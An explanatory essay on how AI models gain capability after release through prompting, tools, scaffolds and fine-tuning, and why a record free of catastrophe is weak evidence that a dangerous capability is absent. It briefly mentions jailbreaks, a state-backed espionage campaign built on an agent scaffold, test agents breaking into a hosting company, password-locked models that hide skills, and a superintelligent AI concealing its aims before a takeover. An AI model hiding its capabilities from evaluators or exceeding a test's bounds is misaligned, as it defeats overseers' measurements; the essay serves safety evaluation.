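# Capability Gains After Release and What a Clean AI Safety Record Shows

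## The argument from a clean record, and the gap in it

An AI model can become more capable after release, without anyone building a new model. Users find better ways to prompt it, programmers connect it to other software, and anyone who has a copy can train it a little further. This matters for AI safety because people often judge how dangerous a model is by whether its use has led to a catastrophe. Even if many people have used a model for years without one, that record is evidence only about the capabilities they drew out, which may be only a fraction of what the model can do.

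A small, well-documented case began on 15 March 2022, when OpenAI released text-davinci-002, a new version of its GPT-3 language model. In April and May, Kojima, Gu and colleagues tested it for *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems that take several steps to solve. The model got 17.7% right when asked for the answer straight away. Without changing the model, they raised its score to 78.7% by starting its reply with "Let's think step by step". The same sentence raised its score on GSM8K, a harder set of school mathematics problems, from 10.4% to 40.7%.

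The added sentence first leads the model to write out its working. The researchers then feed the question and the working back in, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and read off the number that comes next. A language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it, so the model can build on intermediate results it has written out. Under the plain prompt, it had to produce the final number without any working.

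Wording mattered a good deal. "Let's think", without the rest, gave 57.5% on MultiArith. "Don't think. Just feel." gave 18.8% and "Abrakadabra!" gave 15.5%, both close to the model's score with no added sentence. The full sentence barely changed scores on single-step arithmetic or commonsense questions. (On StrategyQA, a commonsense set, a different phrase for requesting the final answer raised the plain prompt's score from 12.7% to 54.3%, close to the 54.8% reached with the sentence.) Small models did not benefit.

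The trick was not entirely new. Kojima and colleagues acknowledge that Reynolds and McDonell had shown a similar sentence working on a simple arithmetic problem in 2021, without measuring its effect across a test set. So a sentence of this kind was in print before OpenAI released the model, but the size of its effect became known only afterwards.

### What a model is, and what people build around it

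Training a model adjusts its weights, a very large set of numbers that Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes as "the parameters that define their behavior". Ordinary use doesn't change the weights. The user supplies text, called a prompt, and the model continues it one token (roughly a word or part of one) at a time. Each token takes computation to produce, so a model that can write ten thousand tokens before it answers can spend far more computation on a problem than one that must answer in ten.

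Release means giving people outside the company access to the model. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send in prompts, as OpenAI did with text-davinci-002. It can then watch for misuse, alter the model or switch it off. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on policy for open-weight AI, points out that nobody can recall such a model. Users of an open-weight model can also train away its built-in safeguards or get past them by jailbreaking, which means wording a prompt so that the model disregards them.

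Tools are programs that a model can call, such as a web browser, a command line or a code interpreter. A scaffold, also called a harness, is software that keeps the model working through a longer task. It gives the model the goal, carries out each action the model writes, returns the result as new text, stores notes and repeats the process. Unlike tools and scaffolds, fine-tuning changes the model's weights. It trains a finished model further on a comparatively small amount of data, and usually costs very little compared with the original training.

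Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, by any of these means. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* adds two more techniques: generating several answers and keeping the best, and having several copies of a model criticise one another's work. The institute, a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities, warns that testers who skip such techniques may significantly underestimate what skilled or malicious users could achieve. Combining techniques can raise scores further. Kojima and colleagues found that PaLM, a large Google model, scored 12.5% on GSM8K with the plain prompt, 43.0% with the step-by-step sentence, and 70.1% when they also sampled many lines of reasoning and took the most common answer.

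MultiArith and GSM8K are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark score depends on both the model and the set-up. In the spring of 2022, for example, text-davinci-002 had a separate MultiArith score for each way of asking the questions.

### The argument as its proponents make it

The simplest form of the argument from a clean record starts from the premise that capable models have been available for years to people with all kinds of motives. If these models could help someone cause a catastrophe, the argument goes, somebody would have caused one or come visibly close by now. Nobody has, so the models probably cannot, and governments should not restrict them based on speculation.

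Published versions of the argument are more careful than that. Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only when the evidence meets a minimum threshold of confidence. Brooks, who used to lead public policy at Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, finds "little evidence that open models are driving a material increase in catastrophic risk". He reasons that the best models offered bad actors only negligible advantages, and that other defences, such as screening by synthetic-biology suppliers, still worked. The claim about negligible advantages was a judgement on the models of August 2025 and has to be reassessed for each new generation. The claim about defences depends less, if at all, on what a model can be made to do.

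*AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, uses a track record differently, to answer the fear that an AI system might take an instruction too literally and cause a catastrophe by carrying it out. They argue that long before anyone let a system make consequential decisions, it would have to "demonstrate reliable performance in less critical contexts", and a system without common sense would fail there. They do not claim that such a record proves a system safe. They treat deception by AI systems as an engineering problem that needs attention throughout deployment, and they rely mainly on defences outside the model, such as email filtering and hardened infrastructure.

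Kapoor and Narayanan address the burden of proof in a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They agree that AI poses misuse risks, but argue that a restriction based on anticipated harm needs a stronger justification than one based on demonstrated harm. They cite the precedent of fuzzers, programs that automatically search software for flaws and have for years found vulnerabilities on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download fuzzers, and defenders made them a core part of their work. Kapoor and Narayanan add that earlier transitions in computer security were not painless, and that attackers had the upper hand for a time.

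All of these arguments are stronger if danger arrives gradually, and Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, states that assumption explicitly. Alexander reasons that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times more effective, and that an attack that killed two people instead of one would be enough to prompt a harsh government crackdown on open models. On this view, small disasters come before large ones, so a period without even small disasters is reassuring. He makes an exception for a takeover by a superintelligent AI, which would have every reason to hide its intentions until it was ready. He also acknowledges that bioterrorists are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack between the doubling and the thousandfold increase, which is the weak point in his argument.

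### No catastrophe is a different claim from no incidents

A clean record here is a period of use in which nobody observed a catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of mass deaths or the lasting failure of systems a society depends on. Smaller harms don't count against it, and some have occurred. In the autumn of 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and used it for cyber espionage, according to *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper on capability gains that do not come from the underlying model. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, as the evaluation organisation METR reported the following month. The programmer who blogs as antirez calls the outcome of that episode a joke and expects the first serious AI incident still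 to come, probably inside a leading laboratory.

Anyone who appeals to the record should therefore say whether they mean a record free of incidents or one free of catastrophe. There have been incidents but, as far as is publicly known, no catastrophe. An incident can also support either side of the argument. In the espionage campaign, someone used a scaffold they had built to get harmful work out of a released model, but the harm stayed well short of catastrophe.

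### The counter-argument

The reply to the argument from a clean record accepts the record as accurate. It disputes how much anyone can infer from it, and it has four premises:

1. A harm that depends on a capability can occur only if something elicits that capability from the model.
2. During the period of the record, elicitation fell short of what the model could reach.
3. Stronger elicitation later becomes cheap, and it spreads.
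4. While elicitation fell short, the record would have looked much the same whether the capability was latent (already supported by the weights, though no set-up had shown it) or absent.

The conclusion is that a clean record is weak evidence that the capability is absent.

The arithmetic experiments by Kojima and colleagues, which compared models of very different sizes, are a small example of this pattern. Under the plain prompt, larger models scored no better than smaller ones, or only slightly better. When the step-by-step sentence was added, the large models pulled far ahead, while the small ones stayed roughly where they were. Someone who had seen only the answers to the plain prompt would have seen much the same failures from every model. Concluding that the models couldn't solve this kind of problem would have been right for the small ones and wrong for the large ones, and the observer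 could not have told the two apart from those failures. Arithmetic is harmless, and a benchmark has an answer key and no opponents, so the experiment shows that the pattern can occur but not how often it occurs with abilities that could do great damage.

Premise 1 is close to true by definition, but it is easy to read too narrowly, because elicitation need not be deliberate. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes cases where a human adversary modifies a model or builds a scaffold around it from cases where something the model encounters in ordinary deployment unlocks dangerous behaviour without anyone intending it. The premise also limits the argument's scope. Many harms, such as confident falsehoods in everyday answers, require no ability beyond what users already see, and for those the record can be taken more or less at face value.

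Premise 2 is empirical, but it has no definite content until someone specifies who "could reach" the capability, with how much money, and in how long. Goemans and colleagues observe that developers have begun to ask what an actor with given resources could elicit from a model in a given time, rather than what the model is capable of. They hold that developers cannot predict every use their models will meet. Redwood Research says that when weights are published, the developer probably cannot assemble a test team that stands in for the whole machine-learning research community. Goemans and colleagues also report the objection that the underlying model still limits what scaffolds and extra computation can achieve, and that many of the most striking demonstrations used models at or near the frontier. The size of the shortfall will differ between models and between tasks, and only measurement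 can determine it.

Premise 3, also empirical, concerns what gains cost and how they spread. Anyone could copy the step-by-step sentence for free. A complicated scaffold takes expertise and computing power to build and test, but Goemans and colleagues note that once people know the recipe, it spreads freely, unlike the weights of a proprietary model. Other gains may never spread. Goemans and colleagues also describe improvements that come from combining a model with restricted assets that only a few governments hold, such as classified data on pathogens or undisclosed software flaws. The premise is strongest for open-weight models, and Brooks himself grants that if their dangerous capabilities come to light only after release, it may be impossible to withdraw them.

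Premise 4 concerns how likely a clean record would have been if the capability was latent, compared with how likely it would have been if the capability was absent. If the two probabilities are nearly equal, the record should hardly change anyone's mind. Premise 4 does not follow automatically from premise 2. A person could accept that users fell well short of a model's limits and still hold that a dangerous ability would have left traces, such as half-successful attacks or near misses, even under clumsy use. Alexander's gradualism supports this view, and the likelihood of such traces also depends on how many people tried and how hard they tried.

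Accepting all four premises would remove one reason for believing that a particular model cannot help to build a weapon, but it would not give anyone a reason to believe that it can. It would not affect Brooks's argument about defences elsewhere or Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about human control, since neither needs the model to be weak. It would most weaken the position of someone who had no other evidence and treated several years without incident as a measurement of what the model could do.

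## Latent, shown and added capability, and how gains are measured

The idea of a latent capability assumes that a system can have an ability without displaying it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) allows for this by adopting a philosophical definition from Harding and Sharadin, under which a machine-learning system can do something if it would reliably succeed at it when it tried.

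"Trying" means that the model's output is best explained as aimed at the task. It doesn't imply that the model wants anything. Suppose a model answers 63 when asked for 46 + 17. It may have added the numbers, or it may have repeated a memorised answer. A model that adds will change its answer if the experimenter changes 17 to 18, but not if the experimenter replaces the plus sign with the word "plus". A model that has memorised an answer key may keep answering 63 whatever the numbers are.

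The definition allows any prompt wording and any software around the model. A model has a capability if it reliably succeeds when it tries under at least one set of conditions. By this standard, text-davinci-002 could solve most MultiArith problems from the day OpenAI released it, although it got fewer than one in five right with the plain prompt.

The definition also separates ability from willingness. Training a chat model to refuse harmful requests mainly makes attempts rarer, and the model may be just as competent as before when a jailbreak gets it to try. But if no prompt could ever get the model to attempt a task, it would be odd to say that it could do the task, even though it might succeed if it tried. One fix is to require a realistic chance that the model makes an attempt. That chance depends on how many times someone can prompt the model, so the definition needs to specify a number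 of prompts.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) points out that a language model gives some probability, however tiny, to nearly every string of tokens. Given unlimited samples, even a poor model would eventually write a correct proof of a hard theorem. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) therefore defines a capability as the targets a system can reach within stated limits on work and input. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a task as feasible only if the model's chance of success exceeds zero by a set margin, which excludes lucky guesses.

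### Why a success proves more than a failure

A model can do a task if at least one affordable set-up makes it succeed reliably, and a good demonstration can establish this. It is harder to establish that a model cannot do a task, because nobody can try every affordable set-up and some have not been invented yet.

A model can pass a test without having the capability the test is meant to measure. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing gets about one question in four right, though the chance of guessing ten in a row is only about one in a million. The answers may also have been in the training data, or the prompt may have given them away. *From Grind to Grasp* calls a test sound if every output that passes meets the goal, and complete if every output that meets the goal passes. A pass proves capability only on a sound test. A capable model can fail an incomplete test,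 for example because the grading program accepts only numerals and the model writes the number as a word.

Even on a complete test, a model may fail because the prompt was poor, because it refused, or because it lacked something the task depends on. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which concerns models that handle images as well as text, offers a way to check for the last of these: measure a model's success rate on a task, then measure it again after supplying correct answers to the earlier steps. If a model misreads a chart and then gets a percentage wrong, giving it the right readings tests whether it can calculate percentages. If it still fails, the case that it lacks that ability is much stronger.

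Failures are still evidence, and their weight depends on what the testers tried. Three hundred independent failures in a row make it unlikely that the success rate exceeds 1%, because a model that succeeded 1% of the time would produce such a run less than one time in twenty. But that result has little bearing on a different scaffold or a fine-tuned copy. Skilled, well-funded testers who have tried many different set-ups can reasonably conclude that an ability is probably absent, at least for people with no more resources than they had. They can still be wrong. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) notes that people have brought out previously latent capabilities in numerous cases, sometimes long after a model's release.

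### Eliciting a capability and creating one

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so strictly speaking the model that succeeds afterwards isn't the model that failed before. The training may have brought out an ability the original weights already supported, or it may have added a new one. Two theoretical papers from 2026 try to distinguish these cases in different ways.

Li and Liu distinguish elicitation from creation by what the original model could already produce. They call the set of behaviours it can produce within a finite budget its accessible support. Elicitation makes behaviours in this set more frequent, while creation adds new ones to it. They developed this idea in response to a debate in which people often describe supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce examples, as mere imitation and credit reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, with discovery.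 Li and Liu argue that neither label determines whether training elicits or creates capability, since examples can carry knowledge the model lacked and rewards can amplify what it already did occasionally.

Their mathematics shows how large an improvement can be without anything new appearing. Reinforcement learning on language models usually penalises the model for drifting from its original behaviour. Under that penalty, the best achievable result for two possible answers, *a* and *b*, satisfies

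log(q_a / q_b) = log(p_a / p_b) + (R_a − R_b) / β

where *p* stands for the probabilities before training, *q* for those after it, *R* for the rewards and *β* for the strength of the penalty. The logarithms are natural ones. Take a right answer that the model gives once in a thousand samples, and treat all the wrong answers as a single rival. If the reward advantage divided by *β* is 6.9, the right answer becomes as likely as the wrong one. If it is 13.8, the model answers correctly 99.9% of the time. A benchmark would register a jump from 0.1% to 99.9%, though the model gave that answer before training too. An answer with an original probability of one in a million would only draw level at 13.8, and no finite reward could raise a probability of exactly zero.

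Li and Liu distinguish four situations on this basis. In the first, a behaviour appears in ordinary sampling, and training merely makes it dependable. In the second, the behaviour is rare but turns up if someone takes enough samples. In the third, it requires a chain of improbable intermediate steps that repeated sampling seldom completes, so reaching it takes tools, feedback on each step, or a search that keeps promising partial solutions. In the fourth, it lies outside the model's support and needs new information or a different learning process. This last case is an idealisation, because language models almost never give a string a probability of exactly zero. In practice, it covers anything too improbable for the available budget.

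The account suggests sampling the original model many more times to see whether the behaviour appears. But *On Distinguishing* is a position paper without experiments, and Li and Liu say there is no unique way to measure accessible support. The boundary depends on the sampling budget, so two people who take different numbers of samples could classify the same improvement differently and both be right.

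Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure how much information the training put into the weights. They begin with the model's loss on an example, which expresses in bits how improbable the model rated the right answer. The loss is zero if the model was certain of that answer, one bit if it gave it a probability of one half, and about ten bits if it gave it one in a thousand. They record the loss on each example just before the model trains on it, add up these losses, and subtract what the finished model would incur on the same number of new examples:

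excess description length = (sum of losses before training on each example) − n × (finished model's average loss on new examples)

In a hypothetical example, two models start with a loss of 3 bits per example, train on 1,000 examples and finish at 0.5 bits. The first stays at 3 bits for ten examples and then drops to 0.5, so its excess over the final loss is 10 × 2.5, or 25 bits. The second improves steadily throughout, with an average loss of 1.75 bits, so its excess is 1,000 × 1.25, or 1,250 bits. The two models match both before and after training, but the second absorbed fifty times as much information. On this account, the first model probably had the ability already and needed only a cue, while the second learned it from the training.

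A cue can be very short. Donoway and colleagues point out that a model asked "What is 2 + 2?" could reasonably give the number or remark that this is a simple addition problem. One example is enough to show which kind of reply the user wants. The measure also passes a basic check. If someone assigns the training answers at random, the excess is near zero, because the model can learn nothing that helps with new examples.

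Donoway and colleagues state that a latent capability and an absent one can produce identical scores before any fine-tuning. This is premise 4 of the counter-argument, applied to a laboratory test. They also preview experiments on models with 1 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). When they first taught a model multiplication in a different notation, the later task began to look like elicitation, and the information it required fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100.

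*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* addresses the question by limiting how many of a model's parameters training can change. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. A hundred 32-bit parameters hold 400 bytes, about as much as a few sentences of text. A complex skill seems unlikely to fit in so little space, so most of it was presumably already in the model.

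The value of the information measure depends on the training method, and Donoway and colleagues have worked it out only for supervised fine-tuning. Experimenters can also mistake learning an answer format for learning a skill unless they score only the answer. They also need training examples of the task, which may be hard to obtain or unwise to assemble if the task is dangerous.

The two accounts can also conflict. A model trained to hide a skill unless the prompt contains a password, as in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, might almost never show that skill in samples taken without the password. Li and Liu's check would then classify the skill as out of reach, even though a few training examples might bring it out using very few bits.

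### A calculator, a thousand examples and a billion tokens

A model that used to get long multiplications wrong can get them right with a calculator. The calculator does the multiplication, so that capability belongs to the combined system. The model still has to recognise when to calculate, write the request in the right form and use the result, and that ability may well have been latent.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) discuss Toolformer in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Toolformer is a version of GPT-J, a small open-weight model, fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a question-answering system, a translator and a calendar. The fine-tuning used about 0.1% as much computation as the original training. Toolformer then beat GPT-3, which had taken about twenty times as much computation to train, on benchmarks of factual knowledge,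 mathematics and questions about dates. It showed no significant improvement in translation, despite having a translator. It would be misleading to call all of this either elicitation of GPT-J or a new capability of GPT-J, because much of the factual knowledge came from outside the model and the weights never acquired it.

If a user puts a thousand examples in a model's prompt, the weights don't change and the help lasts only as long as the prompt. *From Grind to Grasp* calls this assistance, as distinct from learning, which leaves a lasting change in the system. Fine-tuning on the same examples is learning in that sense, but it may still be elicitation, meaning that it brings out a capability the model already had. A thousand examples of a house style probably bring out something the model could already do, while a thousand records of unpublished laboratory results may teach it something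 new, so the number of examples isn't enough to distinguish the two. How the loss falls during training would help.

A billion tokens of computation can bring some problems within a model's reach without changing its weights or, if it works alone, the information available to it. If each attempt at a problem uses 10,000 tokens, the model can make 100,000 attempts. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, it should produce about ten solutions. If one in a billion succeeds, there is only about one chance in 10,000 that it will produce any.

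Somebody also has to find the ten good solutions among the 99,990 bad ones. An automatic test may be enough for a computer program, but each check of a laboratory procedure could take weeks and cost more than the tokens. When an outside checker picks the winner, it contributes to the result, so the achievement again belongs to the system rather than to the model alone. The ability is latent in the model only given that budget and a way to recognise success.

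### Where the line matters

The hazard from a fine-tuned model depends mostly on how much money, expertise and data an attacker needs, and how many people have those resources. Whether the training taught the model a skill or surfaced one it already had matters much less, because the harm to a victim is the same either way.

The distinction between latent and added capabilities gives some indication of how hard a capability is to obtain. Donoway and colleagues argue that people with few resources may be able to elicit a latent capability, whereas teaching a missing one takes more information and presents a more predictable barrier. Teaching a model a dangerous skill by example also requires good examples, and the people best placed to write them already have the skill. There are exceptions in both directions. Giving a model a calculator adds a capability for almost no money, while using a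 billion tokens to elicit a latent one can be expensive.

When a model shows a new ability after release, whether earlier testers did their job depends largely on where the ability came from. If a well-known prompt would have revealed it, the testers made a mistake in missing it. If it depended on a method invented a year later, they could not have run the test, though they could have left a margin for such discoveries. If it came from data that someone else added after release, their finding about the original model may have been correct.

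How much a clean record shows about a capability depends on whether the set-ups people used during the period would have revealed it. A latent capability makes the record a poor guide even to the model people were using. If the capability was added later, the record covers a different system, much as a car's safe history is little evidence about the same car with a different engine. People can expect others to modify an open-weight model, so anyone who relies on its record has to allow for both latent and added capabilities.

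### Dating a gain

Readers can easily mistake other things for improvement after release. To check a claim of improvement, they can ask whether the model's weights changed, who changed them, and whether the better result came later or only from a better set-up at the same time.

| What someone compares | Example | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| The same weights before and after people apply a later technique | text-davinci-002 with the plain prompt and then with the step-by-step sentence | A post-release gain |
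| Two set-ups at the same date | PaLM with and without written-out reasoning | An elicitation gap |
| Old and new weights under one product name | GPT-3 in 2020 and its 2022 version, text-davinci-002 | An improved product |
| A released model and a cheap outside modification of it | GPT-J and Toolformer | Counted as a post-release gain |

Only an improvement from applying a later technique to unchanged weights is direct evidence of a post-release gain. Comparing set-ups available on the same date shows how much capability a weak set-up can hide, which bears on premise 2, but it doesn't show improvement over time. It is evidence of a post-release gain only if people were limited to the weaker set-up when the model was released. The right baseline is therefore the best method known at release, since a weaker one would exaggerate the gain.

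A model with new weights is a new release, even if it keeps the old name. The developer trained the new weights and could have tested them before customers had access. Any gain is evidence of the developer's progress, not of what the old weights could do. Users of a hosted model often cannot see the switch. A record that refers only to a product name may therefore combine several models, some of them used for a few months at most.

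There are good reasons to count cheap fine-tuning by outsiders as a post-release gain, even though it changes the weights. Outsiders do it after the developer's tests are over, and with an open-weight model they need nobody's permission. Many people who could never afford to train the original model can afford to fine-tune it. The result also depends almost entirely on the released model, since without it the outsider would have to pay for the whole training run. If the original model's clean record is used as evidence that publishing it was safe, that record has to cover what people can readily turn the model into. However, "cheap" has to be defined with a figure. In Davidson and colleagues' survey, fine-tuning on a carefully cleaned set of scientific and technical text used about 10% as much computation as the original training, which for a large model is more than most outsiders can afford.

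### Points, ratios and time horizons

Having dated a gain, one still has to say how big it is, and the choice of unit can change the answer. Kojima and colleagues' results with the step-by-step sentence look like this in three common units:

| Unit | MultiArith (17.7% to 78.7%) | GSM8K (10.4% to 40.7%) |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points gained | 61.0 | 30.3 |
| Right answers, after divided by before | 4.4 | 3.9 |
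| Wrong answers, before divided by after | 3.9 | 1.5 |

The results of the same experiment can be correctly described in three ways. The gain on MultiArith was twice as large as the other gain in percentage points, nearly the same when counted by right answers, and much larger when counted by errors.

The distortions are worst at the ends of the scale. A rise from 0.1% to 1% is less than one percentage point but a tenfold increase in successes, and on a test of a thousand questions it amounts to nine more right answers. If a model starts from zero, the ratio is undefined. At the top, a rise from 98% to 99.5% is only 1.5 points and adds few right answers, but it removes three quarters of the errors. For a job with a hundred steps that must all go right, that rise lifts the chance of finishing from 13% to 61%, assuming the errors are independent.

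A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes at a stated success rate. It has no built-in ceiling, and most people can picture the difference when a scaffold doubles it from one hour to two. But the estimate needs tasks both shorter and longer than the horizon. If the model completes nearly every task in the set, or hardly any, the figure is an extrapolation. The measured gain also depends on the chosen success rate, since a scaffold that rescues many half-finished attempts may raise the 50% horizon a lot and the 80% horizon very little.

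### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson and colleagues compared techniques tested on different benchmarks by converting each improvement into the extra training compute that would have produced it. Calculating this compute-equivalent gain takes four steps. The example uses PaLM, which Google trained in several sizes, and the GSM8K benchmark.

1. Measure the score of a model without the technique. The model is PaLM with 62 billion parameters and a standard prompt.
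2. Measure the same model's score with the technique. Here the technique is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt includes a few problems with the reasoning written out.
3. Estimate how much training computation a model would need to reach the improved score without the technique. PaLM with 540 billion parameters and a standard prompt still scored lower than the smaller model did with chain of thought. The answer must therefore be more than the larger model's training used.
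4. Divide that amount by the computation that went into training the smaller model.

A common estimate of training computation is six operations per parameter per token. Both models trained on 780 billion tokens, so the smaller took about 2.9 × 10²³ operations and the larger about 2.5 × 10²⁴. The ratio is 8.7, which Davidson and colleagues round to 9. This ratio is a lower bound because the larger model fell short of the target. For this task, adding a few worked examples to the prompt helped at least as much as a nearly ninefold increase in training computation.

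Like the simpler units, this one works poorly at the ends of the scale, but for a different reason. It depends on the curve that relates training computation to score. That curve is almost flat near 0%, where models of every size fail, and near 100%, where they all succeed, so a small improvement there corresponds to an enormous amount of training. Davidson and colleagues give no figure when the bare model cannot do the task at all. Some of their largest figures should be read with caution for related reasons. They put one agent's gain on a question-answering benchmark at about 400, but they had only two data points for the curve and call the estimate very uncertain.

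Extra training tends to improve a model on all kinds of problems, while a technique may help with only one kind, so a gain of 9 on school mathematics doesn't make a model equivalent to one with nine times the training. InstructGPT, OpenAI's version of GPT-3 fine-tuned to follow instructions, had a gain above 3,900 for following instructions and none on many other language benchmarks.

Davidson and colleagues sorted the techniques they surveyed in 2023 into five types. These are some of their estimates:

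| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Cost per use, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | Above 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Chain of thought | Above 9 on many benchmarks | None | Up to 10 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions | Above 10 on a programming benchmark | None | About 80 times |
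| Choosing among solutions | A second model that rates 100 candidate answers | Above 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Better fine-tuning data | A small model trained on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | About 2.5% | Unchanged |

Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and many had a gain above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. These figures leave out human labour, which can be the larger expense for a complicated scaffold. They also keep the cost per use separate from the gain, and that cost matters more to a company serving millions of users than to someone who needs one good answer.

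Davidson and colleagues took scores from other people's papers and ran no experiments themselves. They could often give only a lower bound, and they say that they don't have high confidence in the individual estimates but consider them informative in aggregate. However, researchers publish techniques that work, so a survey of published techniques will overstate the typical gain from everything people tried. The lower bounds have the opposite effect, and we can't tell from the survey which effect is stronger. The definition also assumes that each model made the most efficient use of its training computation. That is unlikely, because PaLM models of very different sizes were all trained on the same number of tokens.

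The survey's 2023 figures describe the models of that time. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the chain-of-thought estimate with results from more recent models, they found smaller gains. Developers have since trained many models to reason at length by default, so users of those models get much of that benefit at release and have less left to discover. This is a reason not to estimate a current model's gains after release by multiplying its training compute by five or twenty.

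Many of the figures, including PaLM's, are also same-date comparisons. The clearest post-release cases in the survey often have no figure. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and by April the top trending project on the code-sharing site GitHub was AutoGPT, a scaffold that let the model set its own sub-tasks and use the internet. Another group connected GPT-4 to web search, hardware manuals and a liquid-handling robot. Given a short instruction such as "Synthesize Ibuprofen", the system could look up the chemistry, plan a procedure and write the code to run the equipment. A language model without added tools cannot operate a robot, no matter how much it is trained, so the compute-equivalent gain for that improvement is undefined.

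## Prompts, tools and agent scaffolds: large gains and null results

Developers and outside programmers have more than doubled some models' test scores by building better software, or scaffolds, around them. On other tests, an elaborate scaffold has done no better than a simple loop. The gain depends largely on what the scaffold supplies at each step and whether the model needs it.

### How a scaffold raises performance

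METR built a simple scaffold for a study of GPT-4 agents in March 2024. It had only a basic loop of action and result, with a command line and a Python interpreter as tools.

Suppose a model has to repair a web server that won't start. Without a loop, it has to guess the fault from the description and write out a complete repair. With a loop, it can read the error log, find that another program is using the server's port, stop that program and try again. The port conflict was recorded in the log, but it was in neither the model's weights nor the prompt. If the restart fails, the model can use the new error message in its next attempt.

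Corrections matter most on long tasks, because errors accumulate. If a single uncorrected mistake makes a twenty-step task fail, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will succeed about 12% of the time. If feedback lets it correct half of its mistakes, it will succeed about 36% of the time, so a small improvement at each step nearly triples the success rate.

A scaffold can also have the model propose several actions and run only the best. If the model in the example proposed two independent actions at each step and a perfect judge chose between them, it would finish 82% of the time. Real judges make mistakes, and a model's proposals often share the same error, so the actual gain is smaller. METR's most elaborate agent generated eight actions at every step and ran the one a reward model scored highest. The reward model was a version of the same GPT model, fine-tuned on 8,947 human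 ratings of actions. In Triframe, a later METR scaffold, one subagent suggests a strategy, several propose actions and several more compare the proposals.

Long jobs also need memory. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the history of a job outgrows the window, the scaffold can drop the oldest text and lose whatever the model learned early on, or it can have the model summarise the work so far and continue from the summary, which is called compaction. Many current models write private reasoning before each action. If the scaffold deletes that reasoning, the model has to work out its plan again.

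### GPT-4 before and after release

METR's 2024 study covered 195 tasks in 12 families, including repairing servers, cloning a simple web game, answering hard science questions and making rough numerical estimates. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task. With the basic loop, the GPT-4 base model succeeded 5% of the time and OpenAI's June 2023 version 30%. After METR added better prompts, more tools and the reward model, its best agent reached 38%.

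Much of the rise from 5% to 30% may have come before the public had GPT-4. The comparison starts from the base model, which is GPT-4 before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions, and OpenAI had done some of that training before it released GPT-4 in March 2023. The June version also had new weights, which makes it a new release under the dating test. The comparison shows that testing a model before this training could badly underestimate it, and METR recommends fine-tuning models for instruction-following and basic agency before evaluating them.

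The step from 30% to 38% comes closer to a true post-release gain, because METR worked on an existing model and the only extra training was the cheap fine-tuning of the reward model. But each score had a margin of about six points either way, and the difference was not statistically significant. METR took this as tentative evidence that a model is hard to improve much once its developer has trained it competently as an agent. It also called the results inconclusive and expected "substantial headroom to remain".

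The study may have overstated or understated the differences. Two choices could have overstated them. METR kept some task families only if an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo had succeeded at least once, which probably widened the measured gaps between agents of roughly that strength, and it spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model. The differences could also be understated, because METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service and left several obvious techniques untried. Question answering and reasoning also carried about 60% of the weight, and a better file editor helps little with tasks such as making a numerical estimate.

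METR also tried two scaffolds written by others, including AutoGPT, which had topped GitHub's trending list in April 2023. Both did noticeably worse than METR's basic loop with the same model, so a scaffold's popularity does not guarantee good elicitation. METR's tasks allowed only one submission, so it could not fairly test some stronger designs that rely on submitting several answers and learning from each result. These include LATS, the search agent in Davidson and colleagues' survey.

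### Outside systems on puzzles

Some of the largest recent gains are on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, with the same hidden rule turning the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid, and gets two guesses. Official scores come from 120 private puzzles.

ARC Prize (2025), the organisation behind the benchmark, verified that a system built by the company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%. The cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to about $31. ARC Prize classes the system as a refinement loop, which proposes a solution, checks it, and uses the result to improve it. The method suits these puzzles because the solver can test any proposed rule on the example pairs before using it. Poetiq reported similar improvements with Claude Opus 4.5, at around $60 per puzzle.

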